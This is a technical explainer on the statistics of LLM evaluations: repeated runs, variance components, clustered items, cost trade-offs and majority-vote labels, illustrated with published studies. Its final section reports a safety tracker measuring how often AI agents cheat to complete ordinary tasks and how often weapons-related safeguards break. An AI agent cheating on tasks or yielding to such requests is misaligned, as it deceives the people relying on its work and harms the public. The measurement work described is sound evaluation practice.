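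When no rule for handling unclear answers is clearly right, the tester can report the extremes. Suppose 1,000 answers from model A contain 280 yeses, 670 noes and 50 unclear answers. The score is 29.5% without the unclear answers, 28% if they all count as no, and 33% if they all count as yes. Huang and Zhang exclude invalid replies, then similarly test whether their main results in the fixed-choice formats would keep the same direction if every invalid reply had gone one way.

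### When a fresh conversation is the wrong condition

People often use a product in the middle of a long conversation or with months of stored memory. If the score is meant to describe that experience, testing in empty conversations gives the wrong rate, and repeating the test doesn't correct it. A companion app might refuse a harmful request from a new account but comply for someone who has used it for a year. Anthropic advises testing an agent that works in roughly the same way as the one in production, and Microsoft cautions that results from Linux may not apply if most users are on Windows.

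Independence requires every repeat to start from the same state, but that state need not be empty. To test a product with memory, the tester can save an account with a realistic history, restore that copy before each answer, and discard whatever the product stores afterwards. One history represents only one user, so the test needs several histories as well as several items. To measure whether the product gets better or worse as its memory grows, the tester has to run the whole sequence of sessions from the beginning for each repeat.

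Tests of resistance to pressure also need an earlier answer in the conversation. In *Who Flips?* (2026), a model writes an argument for a wrong option in one session, then answers the question in a fresh session before being shown the argument. Huang and Zhang add a control that is identical except that it omits the challenge. Without that control, a tester cannot tell how many of the changed answers would have changed anyway.

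## Averaging repeated runs: what more repeats can and cannot fix

The simplest way to combine several independent answers to each item is to average them, which gives an estimate of the mean per-item rate. Extra runs do not change this estimate on average, but they make it less noisy. They can remove nearly all the noise if the tester wants the model's mean rate on exactly the items in the test, but only part of it, and sometimes almost none, if the tester wants its mean rate on other items of the same kind.

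The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, which is the standard deviation the score would have over many repeats of the whole test. A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, and a sound method produces intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. Much of the current advice on standard errors for LLM tests goes back to Miller, who in 2024 urged testers to report the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

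### Two kinds of variance

Suppose a test has N items and R runs, and the model's rate on item i is pᵢ. A single yes-or-no answer to that item has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 when the rate is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. The *within-item variance* is the mean of these variances over the N items. Averaging R independent answers to each item divides this variance by R.

The rates also differ from item to item, and their variance is the *between-item variance*. It matters if the items are a sample from a larger pool, because another sample might have been easier or harder. An item's average over R answers therefore varies for both reasons, with a total variance of between-item variance + within-item variance / R. The score is the mean of N such averages, so if the items are independent draws from the pool,

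variance of the score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / R) / N.

The standard error is the square root of this. If the target is only the N items in the test, the between-item variance drops out and the formula shrinks to

variance of the score = within-item variance / (N × R).

Model A outputs yes 30% of the time on every prompt, so its within-item variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and its between-item variance is zero. Model B always outputs yes on a quarter of the prompts and never on the rest, so its within-item variance is zero and its between-item variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The table gives their standard errors on 100 prompts, in percentage points. It also includes an example from Miller in which the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a between-item variance of 1/12 and a within-item variance of 1/6.

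| Model | Target | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | These 100 prompts | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A | New prompts | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | These 100 prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | New prompts | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Evenly spread rates | These 100 prompts | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Evenly spread rates | New prompts | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

For model B, one run gives the exact score on these prompts, and further runs add no information about its score on new ones. In the evenly spread case, the first few repeats considerably reduce the standard error for new prompts, but on a test of 100 prompts no number of repeats can bring it below 2.9 points.

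After one run, models A and B look almost the same. With yes-or-no answers, the variance between items and the variance between repeated answers to the same item always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the mean rate. A single run is therefore enough to estimate the total variance, but not how much comes from each source. The total is enough to calculate a standard error on new items. A tester needs at least two answers per item to calculate a standard error for the fixed test or to find out whether more repeats would help.

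The standard error for new items is the standard deviation of the N per-item averages divided by √N. This already includes both kinds of variance. For the fixed test, the standard error is the square root of V/(N × R), where V is the average over the items of p̂(1 − p̂) × R/(R − 1) and p̂ is an item's observed rate. The factor R/(R − 1) corrects for the small number of answers. If an item's true rate is 50% and the tester takes two answers, they will agree half the time, giving a variance estimate of zero. The uncorrected estimate therefore averages 0.125 when the true variance is 0.25.

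### Sixteen models and 99 programming problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how the variance divides on a real test for 16 models in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They took the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site, and had each model solve every problem in Python five times with each of two prompts. They set the temperature to 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it. LeetCode's judging system marked the programs. They excluded one problem because five requests for it returned nothing, which left 99 problems and 15,840 marked answers.

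Most problems were either easy or hopeless for a given model. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on 79.7% of them, so there was little within-item variance for repetition to remove. The study expresses this as a *variance ceiling*, the largest factor by which unlimited repetition could reduce the variance of a one-run score:

ceiling = 1 + within-item variance / between-item variance.

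The ceiling is 1 for model B, 3 for evenly spread rates and infinite for model A. Among the real models, excluding two with inconsistent settings, the median ceiling was 1.34, and the range was from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. Because the width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, endless repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

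The researchers then ranked the models and tested whether the data could separate each model from the next one down. They drew 99 problems at random from the 99, with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They also redrew the five runs within each problem, recomputed every score, and repeated this 2,000 times. They called a pair unresolved if the higher-ranked model did not stay ahead consistently enough to meet the 95% standard. Twelve of the 15 neighboring pairs were unresolved, including every pair among the top three: Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.7%, o4-mini at 86.1% and DeepSeek-R1 at 84.0%. GPT-4.1 finished 0.6 points above GPT-4.1-mini but stayed ahead in only 57% of the redraws.

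That result concerns new problems, but on these 99 problems the same data distinguish more of the models. Qwen-Plus scored 63.6% and GPT-4.1 59.6%, and the published within-item variances imply a standard error of only 1.5 points for that gap. Qwen-Plus was therefore almost certainly better on this set, though the data are not enough to show that it is better at LeetCode problems in general.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge limits on how far their ceiling applies. A higher temperature would probably raise it, as would a test with more problems of medium difficulty. Many current models run only at their default temperature, so a ceiling measured at 0.3 may well be too low for them. The measured ceiling would also be too low if a provider had returned cached answers, because repeated runs would then look perfectly consistent. The study could not rule this out, though only Qwen-Turbo's results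 came close to that pattern. The LeetCode problems were chosen because they were recent, rather than sampled at random from a defined population, so "new problems" is a somewhat idealized target.

### Counting every answer as a separate item

Asking 99 questions five times each gives 495 answers. Miller warned against using 495 as the sample size in the formula for the standard error of a percentage, because answers to the same question are not independent draws from the pool of possible questions. Even when every conversation is fresh, two answers to the same question resemble each other more than answers to two different questions do, because they share that question's underlying rate.

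The pooled interval is wrong for both targets. In the LeetCode study, GPT-4.1's pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, but the correct width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the fixed set of 99 problems in the test. Across the models, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. In simulated data based on three of the models, nominal 95% pooled intervals contained the true mean over all problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

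The size of the error is predictable. Let ρ be the between-item variance divided by the sum of the two variances. For new items, the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of

√(1 + (R − 1)ρ).

The median ρ in the LeetCode data was 0.744, which gives a factor of 1.99 at five runs. The measured median factor was 2.05. The factor grows with the number of repeats, so pooling 30 answers per question is a much bigger mistake than pooling two.

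Morales Morillo, Iturralde Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, asked ChatGPT 30 questions about X-rays in orthodontics in March 2025. They asked each question 30 times, in a new chat each time, from two accounts and at three times of day. Experts judged 307 of the 900 answers fully correct. The study reports an accuracy of 34.1% with a 95% interval of 31.0% to 37.2%. The standard formula gives that interval for 900 independent answers, but these answers came from only 30 questions.

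The study also published the number of correct answers to each question, so anyone can redo the calculation. On 21 of the 30 questions, either all 30 answers were correct or none were. Averaging by question first gives a standard error of 7.8 points and an interval of about 19% to 49% for accuracy on questions of this kind. For accuracy on these 30 questions alone, the interval is about 33% to 36%. For estimating accuracy on questions of this kind, the 900 answers are about as informative as one answer to each of 38 different questions.

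The wider interval is the relevant one here, because Morales Morillo and colleagues draw conclusions about orthodontic radiology and compare their 34.1% with accuracies from other dental specialties. They mention that 30 questions may not cover the field. The repeats were still useful because they showed that ChatGPT's accuracy on individual questions ranged from 0% to 100%, which a single run could not have revealed.

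### Small tests and related items

Even an interval based on question averages can be too narrow if there are few questions. The two-standard-error rule relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations of 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and the percentage was lower for smaller tests. The rule fails when a model answers every question correctly, because the estimated standard error is then zero. A score of 20 out of 20, for example, gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

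For a single run, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100% and keeps some width even when every answer is correct. For 20 out of 20, Wilson gives about 84% to 100%. Neither interval fixes the error of pooling repeated answers. The LeetCode study used Wilson intervals, and they failed because it counted 495 answers as 495 separate problems. With repeated answers, one workable method is to resample whole items at random, as Zhou and colleagues did. In their simulations with 99 items, the resulting intervals contained the true mean about 95% of the time. With 30 items or fewer, Bowyer and colleagues would prefer a Bayesian model that directly represents how the answers are grouped by item.

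Items can also be related. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and some multilingual tests contain the same question in many languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so N overstates the independent evidence. The remedy is the same as for repeated answers, except that the passage replaces the item. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

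Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, extends the point to problems that share a template. The GSM-Symbolic test contains many versions of each of its grade-school maths problems. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from it and scored a small maths model on each set, with 16 answers per problem. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 different templates. Versions of the same template add little new information, so the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten versions each. In that case, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

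Sharing a source matters less on other tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs from 12 projects, and which project a bug came from explained only about 3% of the variance in whether a typical system fixed it. Even so, Qiu calculates that 40 bugs from two projects give only about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

### Sixty thousand attempts to fix bugs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), a study of SWE-bench Verified, appears to give the opposite advice from the LeetCode study. It tested three open models as coding agents, each in two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and at two temperatures, one of them 0. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total.

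For each combination, the lowest and highest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. This gap tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide for planning. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's standard deviation in the other scaffold rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

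One pair of runs at temperature 0 shows how a small difference can decide whether a run succeeds. The task was to change how Django, a web framework, steps through pages of results. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to look through the source code. The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the problem.

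The study's advice is to run agents several times and to work out in advance how many times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points between two agents, at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs

n ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and 2.8 is the sum of two constants from the bell curve (1.96 and 0.84). With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent and a 1-point difference takes 36. At the lowest standard deviation in the study, 0.7 points, eight runs would be enough for a 1-point difference, and at the highest, 1.8 points, it would take 51. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that many published gains of 2 or 3 points from single runs could be noise.

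The agents in the study solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks on average, which leaves plenty of room for scores to vary between runs. This variation shrinks as scores approach 100%. An agent that solves 95% of 500 tasks has a standard deviation between runs of at most about 1 point, because its within-item variance is at most 0.95 × 0.05.

### Why one study says "more runs" and the other "more problems"

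The formula for n includes only the variation between runs, so its result applies only to these 500 tasks. That is often enough. A developer who has changed an agent's instructions, for example, can reasonably test whether the change had any effect by running the same 500 tasks before and after. On a fixed test the variance is within-item variance / (N × R), which falls toward zero as runs accumulate, so with enough runs the developer can detect any difference, however small.

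Zhou and colleagues mostly ask which model is better at problems like these, and for that question more repeats don't reduce the between-item variance. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Calculated from the mean alone, the standard error of one run for new tasks is √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. Nine runs would reduce it to about 1.6 points, and no number of runs could reduce it below about 1.5. Running two agents 36 times each might therefore establish a 1-point gain on SWE-bench Verified without showing whether the gain extends to other bugs. Testing both agents on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, as the section on comparing models explains.

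The two tests also differ in how much repeats can help. By the same arithmetic, about half of the single-run variance in the DeepSWE-preview example comes from within tasks, which gives a ceiling of about 2, compared with 1.34 for the median model on LeetCode. The estimate of 2 is rough because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain. But it is consistent with the idea that chance can affect the outcome in more places in a long agent task than in a short program, so a ceiling from one kind of test may not apply to the other.

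Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, proposed repeating a test until the *prediction interval*, the range in which the average of another equally large batch of runs should fall, was narrower than 1 point. On their tests of compass directions, the models of the time rarely needed more than three runs at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. This rule works well for making a score reproducible. Averaging 90 runs on each service even showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly differently on the same 100 questions through Microsoft (83.3%) and OpenAI (84.0%). But the prediction interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. With 100 different questions of the same kind, a score of 83% would have a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a reader who took the prediction interval for the whole uncertainty would greatly underestimate it.

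### How to spend a fixed budget

If the number of answers is limited but the number of items is not, the best way to estimate performance on new items is to collect one answer per item. With 500 answers from a model whose per-item success rates are evenly spread, using 500 items once gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while using 100 items five times gives 3.4. For model B, the figures are 1.9 and 4.3. Model A's standard error is 2.0 points under either plan.

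Good items are not free, however. Somebody has to write each one, check the answer and make sure that it has not leaked into training data. Zhou and colleagues include this cost. If an item costs c_item and an answer costs c_answer, a test with N items and R runs costs N × (c_item + R × c_answer). Minimizing the variance for a given total gives the best number of runs:

R* = √( (within-item variance / between-item variance) × (c_item / c_answer) ).

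On the LeetCode problems the first ratio was about 0.28, so R* is about 0.53 × √(c_item / c_answer). If a new problem costs $50 and an answer costs 50 cents, the best number of runs per problem is about five. If a problem costs less than about 3.5 answers, the money is better spent on new problems than on repeats. Small errors in R* do little harm. Five runs would widen the interval by 1.3% if problems were ten times as expensive as the tester assumed, and by 9% if they were a tenth as expensive.

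Most testers use an existing benchmark and cannot add items, so they should normally run every item once before repeating any. After that, Zhou and colleagues suggest two or three runs as a pilot to estimate the two variances. The estimates will be crude. With two runs on half of the problems, the estimated ceiling differed from the value for the other half by about 0.26 on average, which is large when the typical ceiling is only 0.34 above 1. The estimates are still accurate enough to tell a test like model A's from one like model B's.

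*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a plan for testers who can do only a little repetition. The plan estimates the average over a fixed set of planned runs, for example five runs on each of 880 coding tasks, or 4,400 outcomes. One run per task may estimate that average very well, but the tester cannot know this without checking whether other runs would agree. The tester therefore collects one answer to every task, then a second answer to a random selection of tasks, chosen before anyone sees a result. The interval around the estimate is narrower when fewer of the second answers disagree with the first.

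They tried it on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding test, for 16 combinations of model and settings. They compared a sample of 880 first answers and 220 repeats with 1,100 answers picked at random from the 4,400. The method's 95% interval was narrower on average in 15 of the 16 cases, and the median reduction was 30.6%. Quadrupling the repeats to 880 improved this result only slightly. The method did poorly when each outcome consisted of several attempts by an agent, giving the narrower interval in only 6 of 144 comparisons. Like the bug-fixing study's formula, it concerns the fixed tasks, so its intervals don't measure uncertainty about performance on new tasks.

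Repeats matter more, relative to prompts, when the goal is to measure consistency itself. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, considers the probability that a new answer to a yes-or-no prompt differs from the model's usual answer, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. For model A it is 30%. The obvious estimate is the share of answers in the minority, but with few repeats this is too low on average, because the rarer answer is sometimes in the majority by chance. With five answers per prompt, model A's estimate would average about 25%. Adding prompts does not remove this bias, because every prompt's estimate has it.

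Nowak's upper limit on the expected squared error for a budget of B answers is lowest with √(πB/8) prompts and √(8B/π) answers to each. For a thousand answers, that is about 20 prompts with 50 answers each. This split suits the worst case, in which every rate is near 50% and the bias is largest. When most rates are close to 0 or 1, as on LeetCode, the bias is much smaller, and a tester could reasonably use more prompts and fewer repeats. Twenty prompts would be a poor choice for estimating a plain average, whatever the rates.

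### What a large public index does

Published repeat counts seem to vary with the size of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of an index that combines nine tests into one score per model. Eight of the tests appear below, each with two estimates of the standard error on new items, in percentage points, for a model that scores 50%. The first estimate assumes that the model has a 50% chance of passing every item, as in an extreme version of model A. The second assumes that it always passes half of the items and always fails the rest, like model B.

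| Test | Items | Runs | Same rate on every item | Always passes or always fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
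| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 5 | 3.5 | 7.9 |

The ninth test, AA-Briefcase, counts for 15% of the index. Each model does its 91 long office tasks only once, so chance affects its score more than it affects the scores of the other small tests. The score comes from pairwise comparisons, so these formulas don't apply to it directly.

Repeating the small tests is sensible, because one run of 40 or 66 items can be very noisy and the items are hard to replace. But the last column shows that repeats don't remove the error from having so few items. If a model's results on CritPt's physics problems are nearly the same every time, the standard error of its score for problems of that kind is still almost 8 points after five runs, about five times the figure for a single run of HLE-Diamond.

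Readers also need to know what a chart's error bars represent. The research group Epoch AI has run most models 16 times on the science test GPQA Diamond and eight times on the maths test MATH Level 5. Its main charts show one standard error on either side of the mean. Such a bar should contain the true value only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide.

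## Majority labels for yes/no outcomes

An average gives each item a rate, but many testers want a yes/no verdict, such as whether a model answers a particular prompt harmfully. To get one, they ask the same question n times in fresh conversations and label the item yes if the number of yes outcomes reaches a threshold. For a *majority label*, that number must be more than half of n, for example at least two of three or three of five. The score is the share of items labeled yes.

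Let q be the item's rate, the probability that a single answer is a yes. If the answers are independent and n is odd, the probability of a yes label is

P(yes label) = Σ C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n answers are yeses. With three answers, exactly two yeses can come in three different orders, each with probability q²(1 − q), and three yeses have probability q³. The sum is

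3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

The table gives the probability of a yes label for five rates.

| Item's rate (q) | One answer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Majority voting lowers the probability of a yes label for items with a yes rate below one half and raises it for items with a rate above one half. With enough votes, each item's probability approaches either 0% or 100%, so the score approaches the share of items on which the model outputs yes more than half the time. This is a different quantity from an average, which estimates how often the model outputs yes.

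With only three or five votes, the expected majority score also depends on the number of votes. Adding votes shifts it, sometimes by a lot, whereas averaging over more runs reduces noise without changing the expected score. A two-of-three score and a three-of-five score are therefore not comparable, even for the same model on the same items.

### Models A and B change places

Model A answers yes 30% of the time on every prompt, so its expected majority score is 21.6% with three answers per prompt, 16.3% with five, 7.8% with 11 and 2.6% with 21. Model B never changes its answer to a prompt, so it scores 25% for any number of answers. Two-of-three labels therefore give model A the lower expected score, even though it answers yes more often on average.

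If a yes means a harmful answer, model B looks safer by the average, but model A looks safer by the majority label. Model A still gives a harmful answer three times in ten. With three votes per prompt, about half of model A's harmful answers are on prompts labeled no, so they aren't counted, and that proportion rises with more votes.

A single test may not show the reversal, because of chance. With three answers to each of the 100 prompts, model A's majority score has a standard error of 4.1 points and will come out below model B's about three times in four. Averaging the same 300 answers gives a standard error of 2.6 points. The majority score is noisier because it counts an item with two yeses the same as one with three, and an item with one yes the same as one with none.

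### Ties, thresholds and unclear answers

When n is even, the yeses and noes can tie, and the rule for ties may affect the score more than the number of answers does. If a tester takes four answers to each prompt from model A, about 8.4% of prompts will get three or four yeses, and 26.5% will tie with two. The score is 8.4% if ties count as no, 34.8% if they count as yes, and 11.4% if tied prompts are left out.

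Tossing a coin for each tie gives 21.6%, exactly the same as with three answers, because the coin toss has the same effect as discarding one of the four answers at random. A 4–0 or 3–1 split keeps its majority whichever answer is discarded, and a 2–2 split is equally likely to become a majority either way. The fourth answer therefore adds nothing to the label, so an odd number of answers is better.

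The threshold can be higher or lower than one half. A developer looking for prompts that need more safety training might flag any prompt with at least two harmful answers in ten. Under that rule, model A's expected score is 85%. It falls to 35% if the threshold is four in ten and to 4.7% if it is six, while model B scores 25% under all three. With many answers per prompt, model A would score close to 100% for any threshold below 30% and close to 0% for any threshold above it. A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the answers can produce almost any score for a model like A. The extreme thresholds, one yes and all yeses, measure different things, and their formulas come later.

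Unclear answers raise a similar problem. Suppose a model gives two yeses, one no and two unclear replies. Yes has a majority of the three clear answers but not of all five. The tester has to decide in advance which total to use, and whether an item with too few clear answers gets a label.

With more than two categories, the most common label may not have a majority. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen's test of four open models, one request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones, so the most common label, "partial", covers less than half of the 20 answers. Reducing the labels to two categories gives a clear majority, but which label wins depends on how partial answers are counted. Counting them as compliance makes 17 of the 20 answers harmful, while counting them as refusals makes 12 of the 20 safe.

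### Items near one half

More votes settle the label quickly when an item's rate is far from one half, and very slowly when it is close. For a 95% chance that the label matches the model's usual answer, a tester needs roughly

n ≈ 2.7 × q(1 − q) / (q − ½)²

answers. That is about 15 answers for a rate of 30%, 65 for a rate of 40% and 270 for a rate of 45%. At exactly 50% the model has no usual answer, and the label stays a coin toss however many votes the tester takes.

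Voting therefore does little to make the labels of such items reproducible. If two laboratories each take one answer to an item with a rate of 40%, they will agree 52% of the time. If each instead generates five answers and takes the majority, they will agree 57% of the time.

Most tests contain some items like this. In Larsen's data, the share of prompts on which fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label ranged from 6.7% for Gemma 3 12B to 12.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. One remedy is to add a third label. With ten answers per item, a tester could label an item yes if at least eight answers are yes, no if at most two are, and mixed otherwise. Model A would then get a mixed label on about 62% of prompts and model B on none, a difference that simple majority labels don't show.

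### Two of three in a test for social bias

In *Benchmarking Bias in Large Language Models during Role-Playing*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) used majority labels on a large scale to test whether models show more prejudice when they play a role. In one example, they asked whether Asian or European architects' designs are more functional, and offered "I cannot make any choice" as a third option. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B both chose the third option. When the question began "Suppose you are an Architect", GPT-4o-mini chose the Asian architects and Llama-3-70B chose the European ones.

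The current version of the study covers ten models and 32,864 questions of three types: yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions, and open questions that ask why a stereotype is true. Li and colleagues asked every model each question three times at the default temperature, which gave them 985,920 answers. They counted a model as biased on a question if at least two of its three answers were biased. This rule gave 107,580 cases of bias, or 33% of all model-question pairs.

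Li and colleagues say they chose the rule because models are non-deterministic, so a single answer may be a fluke, and because they wanted a fairly strict criterion. They also point out that users seldom ask the same question three times, so users may encounter more bias than the study reports. On average, exactly one of the three answers was biased for 9.1% of the multiple-choice questions and 10.6% of the open ones, and the rule counts all of these questions as unbiased.

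That caution is only half right, because the rule errs in the other direction too. A question with two biased answers counts as fully biased, although one answer in three was fine. The study publishes the share of questions with exactly one and exactly two biased answers, so the average can be worked out from the labels:

average share of biased answers = share of questions labelled biased + (share with exactly one biased answer − share with exactly two) / 3.

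The table applies this to the multiple-choice questions for four of the ten models.

| Model | Questions labelled biased | Average share of biased answers | Questions with mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 32.2% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42.8% | 42.7% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 52.1% | 52.3% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 87.8% | 85.9% | 19.3% |

Users of Mistral-7B would encounter more bias than the majority labels indicate, but users of Llama-3-8B would encounter slightly less. Requiring two biased answers out of three understates bias only for questions with rates below one half, and most of Llama-3-8B's rates were above that. Across all ten models, the two errors nearly cancel, and the figure for multiple-choice questions changes only from 42.4% to 42.8%. The majority rule distorted the results little here because most questions got the same verdict all three times. It would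 distort them more on a test where the models behaved like model A.

The study's detailed method requires bias in at least two of three instances, but its introduction describes the criterion as bias in "more than two out of three instances", which literally means all three. Under that stricter rule, Mistral-7B's score on the multiple-choice questions would be 12.8% instead of 29.3%.

The rules also treat unreadable answers in opposite ways. On a yes/no question, the model counts as biased only if it says yes at least twice, so an unreadable answer counts in the model's favor. On a multiple-choice question, any answer other than the neutral last option counts as biased, so an unreadable answer counts against the model. A model that often ignored the required format would therefore look less biased on yes/no questions and more biased on multiple-choice questions.

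For the open questions, Li and colleagues took majorities at two levels. GPT-4o-mini judged each of the three answers three times, and the majority verdict determined whether that answer was labelled biased. The majority label among the three answers then became the question's label. This label can differ from the majority of all nine verdicts. If the judge finds bias in one answer all three times and in each of the other two answers once, five of the nine verdicts are "biased", but only one answer is labelled biased, so the question is labelled unbiased. Voting at two levels is sensible when the goal is to describe the tested model, because three verdicts on one answer are evidence about that answer and not about what the model would write next time.

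### A majority as ground truth

Larsen used majority labels for a different purpose, to check how reliable a single answer is. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label, partly because some answers were borderline between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged the three labels into two, the average share of prompts with more than one label across the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if they counted as refusals.

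For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then drew some of the 20 answers to each prompt at random and compared their most common label with the most common label among all 20, which Larsen treated as the "ground truth". Larsen did the same at each temperature, using the most common label among the five answers at that temperature as the reference. The table shows how often the labels agreed.

| Answers drawn | All temperatures | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
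|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

With all temperatures pooled, labels based on five answers matched the reference 96.3% of the time, and labels based on ten matched it 97.8% of the time. Larsen concludes that a single answer misclassifies 7% to 8% of prompts, and recommends at least three answers per prompt in a benchmark and ten or more before a decision to deploy a model. The study also finds that higher temperatures require more answers, but its conclusion still recommends three, which falls just short of the study's own 95% standard at temperature 1.0.

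These agreement rates probably overstate how reproducible a label is, because the answers in the sample are also in the reference. If a prompt has two possible labels and a rate of exactly 50%, its label is pure chance. The majority of three answers drawn from a set of five will still match the majority of all five 81% of the time, because the two share three votes. Five new answers would produce the same label only 50% of the time. The overlap matters little for prompts with rates near 0% or 100%, which make up most of the test, but the labels for those prompts were already clear.

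The main reference also combines answers from four temperatures. Users and companies normally run a model at one temperature, and the most common label across all four may not be the most common label at any temperature people use. The last four columns of the table avoid this problem, but they use a reference with only five votes.

The more basic problem is that Larsen's measure counts minority answers as errors. If a model complies with a harmful request three times in ten, a single compliant answer is still an example of something the model really does. Model A's single answers disagree with its long-run majority 30% of the time, so they would look unreliable on this measure. Yet their average is an unbiased estimate of how often model A gives a harmful answer, while using the majority label as ground truth gives a rate of zero. Larsen's percentages are useful to a tester who wants to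 know each prompt's usual outcome, and the study's advice on sample size applies only to that aim. The percentages do not show that single-answer tests misjudge how often a model complies.

### What a majority does to rare failures

Some testers publish per-run rates without applying a majority rule. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which appeared in December 2026. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, against 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. For attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons, the tracker reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt.

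A majority rule would reduce the lowest of these figures to almost zero. When q is small, 3q² − 2q³ is close to 3q². If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 0.8% chance of cheating in every scenario, the chance of a "cheats" label for each scenario would be about 0.02% (one in 5,200) with three runs and about one in 200,000 with five. The published score would be 0%, although a company that gave the agent a thousand similar tasks could expect it to cheat on about eight of them.

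The cheating would still fall well short of a majority even if it all came from one scenario. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios means that the 25 rates add up to 20%, so the agent would cheat in that scenario only 20% of the time. An agent whose average is below 2% cannot cheat more than half the time in any of the 25 scenarios, so with enough runs the majority rule would give it a perfect score.

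At higher rates, the majority score can be well below or well above the average, depending on how the failures are spread across scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is the average of 25 scenario rates, which add up to 200%. If the rates are all equal, majority labels over many runs would give a score of 0%. If the cheating is instead concentrated in three scenarios with rates of about 67% each, those three would be labeled as cheating and the score would be 12%.

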